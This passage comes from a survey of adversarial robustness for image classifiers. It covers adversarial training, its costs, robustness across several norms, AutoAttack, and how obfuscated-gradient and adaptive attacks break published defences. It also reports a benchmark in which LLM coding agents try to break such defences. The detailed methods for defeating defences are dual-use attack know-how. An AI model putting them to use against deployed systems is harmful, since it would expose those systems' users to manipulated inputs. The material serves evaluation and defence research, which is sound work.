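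They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The experiment is strong evidence that higher maxima are hard to reach by following gradients, but weaker evidence that none exist. If three in 100,000 starting points led to a much higher loss, there would still be about a 5% chance of missing it in all 100,000 runs, and a rarer one would probably go unnoticed. The similar losses also mean that near-ties between perturbations are normal, and the argument from Danskin's theorem is weakest in those cases.

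More searching still found more errors. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the PGD-trained network had 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. These drops are small compared with the collapse in accuracy that FGSM training can cause.

### What the search costs

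The most obvious drawback is the extra computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The factor is probably nine rather than eleven (ten attack steps plus the weight update) because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

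The network also has to be larger, because a decision boundary that stays outside a whole ball around every image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% for a standard network, but only from 95.2% to 87.3% for one with layers ten times as wide.

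This loss of clean accuracy has persisted. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 published robust networks with ordinary ones. Where he knew the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture, the average losses were:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
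| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. Some of the robust networks had extra training data, so these figures may understate how much the training method itself reduces accuracy.

An engineer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The TRADES loss, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates the two aims:

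$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels, and KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalizes any perturbation that changes the output, whether or not the output was right. At β = 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger β puts more weight on robustness. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, compared PGD training with TRADES on a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, which is about 8/255. PGD training gave 84.6% accuracy on clean images and 48.8% under attack, while TRADES gave 82.1% and 50.2%. They attacked only 1,000 test images, so the gain of 1.4 points is within sampling error.

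Long training also causes a problem that Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020 and called robust overfitting. After a certain point, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images, because the network's resistance to the worst perturbations of the training images does not carry over to new images. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this happens gradually and even when the training attack is strong. Stopping training early helps, as does using more data.

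### More images and larger networks

The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers got more training data, first by adding unlabelled photographs and then by using images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Bartoldson and colleagues took this much further than anyone before them, training their best network on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, three percentage points above the previous best.

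To find out how far this could go, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. $A$, $B$, $E$ and the exponents are fitted constants, with $B$ and $E$ depending on image quality. More weights and more images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. With good synthetic images, the best use of ten times as much computation was a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest images, it was better to spend most of the increase on the network.

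The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimated would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Training their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion and may be very inaccurate.

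They also showed people the images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy would level off near 90% too. If a perturbation within 8/255 can change the true label, a network that answers as people do would be marked wrong on those images, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target at this radius.

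Progress since then has been slow by this measure. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius and 93.6% clean accuracy. All the networks in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier. The 30 ImageNet networks averaged 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 radius.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing ImageNet classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point lower attack success rate, and a tenfold larger model with a 13.4-point lower rate. The attacks were coloured masks, pasted objects, changes of style and ordinary corruptions. Because the size of these perturbations was not limited, the results don't show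 how robust the classifiers are within a norm ball of any radius.

### A ball of a different shape

The discussion so far concerns the ball used in training, but a ball in another norm contains different perturbations. An ℓ2 perturbation can change a single pixel value by its full length, so complete robustness in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 8/255, or 0.031. The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is about sixteen times as large. An ℓ1 radius of 12, common in tests on CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change twelve pixel values from zero to full brightness.

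Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their example has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $d+1$ features. Feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, which is at least one half, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is Gaussian with a small mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$.

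A classifier that uses only $x_0$ can withstand any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can use all of it to reverse $x_0$. A classifier that adds up the other features resists the ℓ1 attacker, who would have to change many of them. However, an ℓ∞ attacker can defeat it by shifting each feature by only 2η, which turns the mean of one class into the mean of the other.

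Any classifier has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Suppose the ℓ1 attacker reverses $x_0$ on examples of class +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the other features on examples of class −1. Both groups then have $x_0=-1$ with probability $p_0$ and other features centred on +η. Since their features have the same distribution but their labels differ, the classifier's error rates on the two groups sum to 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped.

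Photographs are not built like this, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the theorem applies to them. They tested for a conflict by training CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, on ℓ1 perturbations whose changes add up to at most 2,000 brightness levels, or on both. The "average" strategy trains on the examples from both attacks, and the "maximum" strategy trains on whichever example has the higher loss. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of 1,000 test images that stay correct under all the attacks:

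| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, maximum | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If one network could match the specialist in each norm, union accuracy could reach 66.2%. The best network fell about five points short, so robustness to different norms does conflict somewhat, but far less than in the theorem. Both networks trained on two norms reached 100% training accuracy, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that they memorized images because they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

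An attacker can also combine the norms by using part of the budget for an ℓ∞ perturbation and the rest for an ℓ1 perturbation. This doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the change in the score is a weighted average of the changes the two full perturbations would cause. But it lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with the maximum strategy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Results on MNIST were worse. At radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, networks trained on a single norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy against attacks in that norm, but the best network trained on all three had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the failure to gradient masking. Like earlier PGD-trained digit classifiers, the network had learned to threshold the pixel values. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient below it is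 zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Attacks that use only the network's predictions found the errors PGD missed. Training on a many-step search can therefore fail the same way FGSM training does, by producing a network on which the search doesn't work.

### Searching several balls at once

Running a separate attack for each norm multiplies the computation needed. In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed a single search called multi steepest descent. At each step, it tries one move for each norm, projects each result back onto that norm's ball and keeps the one with the highest loss. The search can therefore switch norms between steps, whereas the maximum strategy chooses only after every attack has finished.

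Patil and colleagues looked for a method that needed less compute. They noticed that the worst perturbations in different norms point in more similar directions after ℓ∞ adversarial training. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations spread over nearly all of about 3,000 directions, but in a TRADES-trained network they were concentrated in about 250. The researchers concluded that adding suitable noise to ℓ∞ training might also protect against perturbations in the other norms.

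Shaped noise augmented processing (SNAP) adds random noise to every image before it enters the network, both in training and in use. Every ten epochs, it computes ℓ2 attacks on a fifth of the training images and gives more noise to the pixel values that these attacks change most, keeping the total amount of noise constant. The network otherwise trains on ℓ∞ adversarial examples, and it classifies each image by averaging its outputs over the noise.

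The gain depended heavily on the type of noise. In PGD training, uniform noise raised union accuracy from 15.0% to 26.6%, Gaussian noise raised it to 31.9%, and Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, raised it to 35.6%. Patil and colleagues think these extreme values resemble ℓ1 attacks, which change a few pixels a lot.

They also retrained the earlier methods on the same network and processor. The radii for all these CIFAR-10 results are 0.031 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1:

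| Training | Clean | Union accuracy | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 84.6% | 15.0% | 354 |
| Average over three norms, 50 steps | 84.8% | 40.4% | 4,217 |
| Multi steepest descent, 50 steps | 81.7% | 47.0% | 1,693 |
| Multi steepest descent, 10 steps | 83.6% | 33.3% | 342 |
| PGD with shaped noise | 83.0% | 35.6% | 403 |
| TRADES with shaped noise | 80.9% | 41.2% | 566 |

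Shaped noise gives better results than the long search when training is limited to a few hours, but the long search does better when time is not a constraint. Most of the gain from noise came in ℓ1, where accuracy rose from 15.0% to 40.1% with PGD training, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.8% to 44.8%. The short training time also made experiments on ImageNet feasible. There, shaped noise raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 12.6% to 32.4% at radii of 2/255 in ℓ∞, 2.0 in ℓ2 and 72 in ℓ1.

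These accuracies were measured using PGD with 100 steps, on only 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Patil and colleagues gave the attack access to the noise distribution and averaged over eight noise samples at each step, a sensible precaution when testing a randomised defence. They give no proof of robustness, so the figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

### Several norms in 2025 and 2026

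Robustness in one norm still transfers poorly to other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench in several norms. Accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across the norms than in ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. Networks trained in ℓ∞ were consistently weakest in ℓ1.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the search by picking one norm at random for each batch, so a training step needs only one attack however many norms there are. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized networks and chooses among them according to the image. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was three points higher than that of multi steepest descent, but still below 20%. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it was nearly four points higher.

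*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter an image's content or appearance, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones.

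Union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights, claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of radii. Both sets have an ℓ1 radius of 12, but the first has radii of 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, while the second has 8/255 and 1.5, which is a much harder test. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. A network with 50% accuracy in one norm and 70% in the other would score 60%, although it can withstand both attacks on at most half of the images.

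## What attacks can show about a defence

Union accuracy counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, whether the attacks search the same ball or different ones. Suppose two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 images. Union accuracy is 60% if they succeed on the same images and 20% if they have no successes in common. Robust accuracy can be no higher than union accuracy, and adding another attack can lower union accuracy but cannot raise it.

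A failed attack is hard to interpret because the image may be robust throughout the ball, the gradient may have pointed the search in the wrong direction, or the attack may have maximized a quantity that has little to do with errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) pointed out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defence's designers have to show that no attack can work.

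### Four attacks with fixed settings

Many early evaluations failed for simple reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or reliance on PGD alone. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every defence (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

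Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the ball, and checks its progress at set points during the 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and then narrows to the most promising part.

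The second attack runs Auto-PGD on a different loss, because the usual one can become flat when a network is very confident. Suppose the correct label has a score of 10 and the next two labels have scores of 4 and 1. The wrong labels then have a combined probability of about 0.3%, which still gives a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's answers, but it lowers that probability to about $e^{-600}$. A computer normally rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem:

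$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example the value is −6/9 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the clean image.

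The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat near the current point and moves towards that boundary. FAB uses gradients of the scores rather than of the loss, so it sometimes works where PGD fails because the loss is flat.

Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, with up to 5,000 tries. The results for five networks show why such a search belongs in the set:

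| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 (Mądry) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
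| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST (Mądry) | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on most CIFAR-10 networks, but it was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. That is probably because digit classifiers that threshold pixel values have no gradient over much of the ball. Square Attack also exposed the weakness of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately makes gradients useless, whereas FAB found no errors on it.

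Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight, and one MNIST network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. The exception differed from its published figure by 0.03 points, and its designers had already tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant. In nine further tests on defences with random components, accuracy was always lower than published, by more than 10 points in seven of them. PGD-trained networks typically lost only a few points.

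### Standings by norm and radius

Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack as the default test for their public ranking. They also invite others to submit results from attacks tailored to particular defences, because designers could otherwise fit their defences to AutoAttack's four standard attacks. AutoAttack remains in common use. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness with the same four attacks.

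The best results in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation give a baseline for each norm and radius:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.1% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 59.2% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 55.3% | 28.3% |

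The tests covered only one ImageNet network in each norm. The best CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 has since risen by about 16 points, to 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison.

The MNIST network at the top of the table has also been proven robust on 93.32% of the test images. Under AutoAttack, it still classified 93.96% correctly, so its true robust accuracy is between these two figures, which are less than one point apart.

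### Defences that spoil the gradient

Two years before AutoAttack, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted an attacker with full access to the network, but none provided a proof. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the published claims.

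One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the network, and the gradient is zero or undefined. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with backward pass differentiable approximation. This method runs the network with the real encoding but computes the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly with the pixel value. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still finds images that the network misclassifies. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for PGD training without the encoding. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because it weakened the attack used in training.

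The same trick works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it. The cleaned image closely resembles the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, fell from a claimed 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Only Defense-GAN, a similar method tested on MNIST, partly resisted the attack, which succeeded on 45% of images.

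### Attacking the average of a random defence

Some defences add fresh noise, drop random parts of the network or resize the image at random each time they classify it. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, and a perturbation that fools the network under one draw of the randomness may fail under another. The attacker cannot know the next draw, so the perturbation has to work on average. The attacker therefore runs the network $n$ times on the same image, computes the loss gradient $g_i$ in each run and follows the average:

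$$\bar g=\frac{g_1+g_2+\dots+g_n}{n}.$$

As the number of runs $n$ grows, the average gradient $\bar g$ approaches the gradient of the average loss over all draws. Researchers call this averaging method expectation over transformation. Suppose the slope along some pixel is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 2%.

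One ICLR 2018 defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Accuracy under another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, also fell to zero once each step of the attack averaged ten gradients.

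Averaging gradients sometimes has a smaller effect. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) studied RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and classification. Averaging ten gradients per step lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further averaging added little. They concluded that the noise partly hides the gradient. The remaining accuracy could be real robustness or a limit of the attack. They also found that adding noise only during classification, to a network trained without it, gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about the noise.

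### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence included some attempt at one. To test whether these attempts were adequate, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each based on a different idea. They broke all thirteen and found that most added no robustness to the underlying network. Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

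k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any point describes only a minute area. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at every step. On the adversarially trained version, accuracy at 8/255 fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left 18.5% on a network with the same defence, so even a diverse set of standard attacks can be far from the worst case.

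The ripple from the discussion of FGSM training shows why averaging works even when the defence itself is not random. The score there was $0.5-t+0.1\sin(20t)$, whose slope at $t=0$ is +1 although the score falls over any longer distance. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives

$$-1+2\,e^{-(20\sigma)^2/2},$$

which is about −0.98 for σ = 0.15. The noise smooths out the ripple and leaves the general trend.

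A defence that tried to detect adversarial images failed in a different way. It added noise to each image and rejected any whose scores shifted too much, and its designers claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. The test could detect PGD, which continues until the network is unusually confident in a wrong label, and attacks that minimize the perturbation, which stop unusually close to the boundary. More PGD steps would not have helped, because PGD was maximizing the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its scores. With averaging over the noise, this attack always fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

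No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which new defences appear and adaptive attacks break them. It counts adversarial training among the few exceptions, though this training greatly reduces accuracy and requires a lot of computation.

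### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient. One is that a single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack under the same limit on perturbation size, as in the tests of the Universal Adversarial Augmenter on CIFAR-100. Another is that an attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one with access. This happened with thermometer encoding, where examples computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' gradient attack lowered it only to 80%.

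Increasing the perturbation radius can show that an attack is faulty. A larger radius should always allow more errors, so if accuracy stays level, the attack's search is probably stuck. If the radius is unlimited, the attacker can replace the image entirely, so any attack that still fails is broken.

The last sign is that random sampling finds errors where a gradient attack finds none. The suggested test is to sample 100,000 or more points from the ball. Finding no errors this way is weak reassurance in high dimensions, since 100,000 draws have a 99% chance of missing errors that fill one ten-millionth of the ball.

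Researchers came to treat the checklist for gradient obfuscation as a test for defences to pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the checklist cannot settle whether a defence that injects noise obfuscates gradients. A gradient-free attack that walks along the decision boundary failed against RobustNet, one such defence. This looks like a good sign, but Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the failure to noise that keeps moving the boundary.

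### Can software find the right attack?

If adaptive attacks need human judgement, an AI agent that can read and run code might supply some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 implementations of defences. Of these, 51 came from researchers' published code and 24 came from a course whose creators had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a set radius of the originals. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

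General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM and extends the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples but only about 13% of the 51 real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the teaching examples and 11 of the real defences, or about 21%.

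Most of the failures came early in the attack process. On the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 defences running in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable and produced a working FGSM attack on 13. When the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix. None of the models tested could attack any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks. Those failures reflect the models' software skills more than the defences' robustness.

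The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the success rates are probably out of date. A successful attack in the benchmark does not always refute the published defence, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings. An agent's failure shows only that the defence withstood that agent's attacks.

### Reading an evaluation: DeepDefense

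Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, claim to suppress the directions in which networks are most vulnerable. Their training penalty encourages the loss gradient at each of the first few layers to point the same way as the features there. At the input, this means that the gradient points along the image vector $x$ itself. With pixel values scaled between −1 and 1, moving along $x$ raises or lowers the contrast, which Lin and colleagues consider mostly harmless. Any perturbation perpendicular to $x$ then satisfies

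$$\nabla_x L^\top\delta=0,$$

so to first order it leaves the loss unchanged.

The argument covers nearly all directions, but only very close to the image, and a loss that is flat at $x$ can still curve upwards a short distance away. The penalty also steers gradient attacks towards changes in contrast, which, according to the paper, should fail, so gradient masking would produce much the same results as real robustness. On test images, the alignment at the first layer was about 0.54, compared with about 0.94 in training. At 0.54, the perpendicular part of the gradient is larger than the part along the features.

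The evaluation on CIFAR-10 looks thorough, with 15 attacks in its main table and five training runs per method. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
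| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

DeepDefense leads PGD training by 50 points under the PGD attack. However, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers DeepDefense's accuracy 17 points further than PGD does, and that is one of the warning signs. Under targeted Auto-PGD, DeepDefense falls below PGD training. The lowest accuracy for PGD training under any attack in the full table is 21.6%, so DeepDefense has no advantage when each method is judged by the attack that lowers its accuracy most.

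The AutoAttack row reports 86% accuracy for the undefended network, which cannot be right if the attacks used the same radius. AutoAttack includes targeted Auto-PGD, which alone reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. The table gives no radius or number of steps that would explain the discrepancy. Lin and colleagues also tested only images that every network classified correctly before the attacks, which probably makes the accuracies higher than they would be on the full test set.

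Several attacks not in the table search for small perturbations or change single pixels. All the networks were about equally vulnerable to the one-pixel attack, and Lin and colleagues accept that their method probably gives little protection against attacks that do not use gradients. The evaluation still needs a working run of AutoAttack at a stated radius and an attack designed for this defence. Such an attack, which the paper does not describe, could remove the part of each gradient that points along the image, so that every step goes in a direction the method is supposed to protect.

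## What random sampling can show about a defence

An attack searches for a single error in the ball around an image, whereas random sampling estimates the fraction of the ball where the classifier errs. That fraction might be a tenth for one image and a billionth for another. Robust accuracy counts both images as failures because each has an adversarial example, but if the camera adds only random noise, the classifier will get the first image wrong far more often.

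*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) presents the failure share, the fraction of the perturbation ball that is misclassified, as a generalization of the yes-or-no verdict on whether the ball contains any errors. It does so because a ball without errors has a share of zero. But the share can also be zero when an adversarial example exists, since a single point has no volume.

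### Counting errors in a sample

To estimate the failure share around an image, an engineer draws $N$ independent perturbations from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, and runs the classifier on each. If $k$ of them cause errors, the estimate is $k/N$. Finding no errors does not mean that the true share is zero. If the true share is $p$, all $N$ draws miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the largest share still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

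$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If 10,000 randomly drawn perturbations cause no errors, an engineer can estimate that the share of perturbations that do cause errors is below about 0.03%. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels, so sampling is practical for networks of any size.

The bound covers one image, one distribution and one radius. An engineer who makes the same claim for 1,000 images should expect up to 50 of the claims to be wrong. For all 1,000 to hold at once with 95% confidence, the bound has to rise from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Measuring a rare error rate precisely takes many draws. If the rate is one in a million, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million draws, because the engineer has to see about 100 misclassifications.

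### A target too small to hit

Take a linear classifier with an ℓ2 margin of 0.5 and test it with perturbations of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation causes an error if its component along the boundary's normal exceeds 0.5. Those perturbations form a cap on the sphere, reaching 60 degrees from the normal on every side. For margin $D$ and length $r$, the cap's share of the sphere is

$$\frac12\,I_{1-D^2/r^2}\!\left(\frac{d-1}{2},\frac12\right)\;\approx\;\frac{r}{D\sqrt{2\pi d}}\left(1-\frac{D^2}{r^2}\right)^{(d-1)/2},$$

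where $I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can compute. The approximation is easy to check by hand. Here the power is $0.75^{1535.5}\approx1.4\times10^{-192}$ and the factor in front is 0.014, so the failure share is about $2\times10^{-194}$.

The classifier is not robust at radius 1, but no feasible random sample would reveal this. A machine that had tested a billion perturbations a second since the beginning of the universe would have had a chance of about one in $10^{167}$ of finding an error. An attacker who follows the gradient finds one in a single step, because a perturbation along the normal only has to be slightly longer than 0.5 to cause an error.

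Random samples give a little information about the margin if the boundary is flat. By the half-space relation, if 10,000 random perturbations of length 1 cause no errors, the margin is at least 0.06. If a trillion cause no errors, it is at least 0.12, so doubling this lower limit takes a hundred million times as many samples. If the boundary is curved, neither result gives a lower limit on the margin.

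### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a method that can estimate much smaller shares than plain sampling can. They give each perturbed image a score,

$$s=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y ,$$

which is the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one. An error means that $s$ is at least zero. Most random perturbations leave $s$ far below zero, but some come closer than others. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses these near misses.

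The method starts with, say, 10,000 random perturbations and sets a threshold at the value of $s$ that the top tenth reach. It discards the rest and copies the top tenth at random until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy through a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the ball or take $s$ below the threshold. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the threshold. The top tenth of the new scores set the next threshold, and the procedure repeats until the threshold reaches zero.

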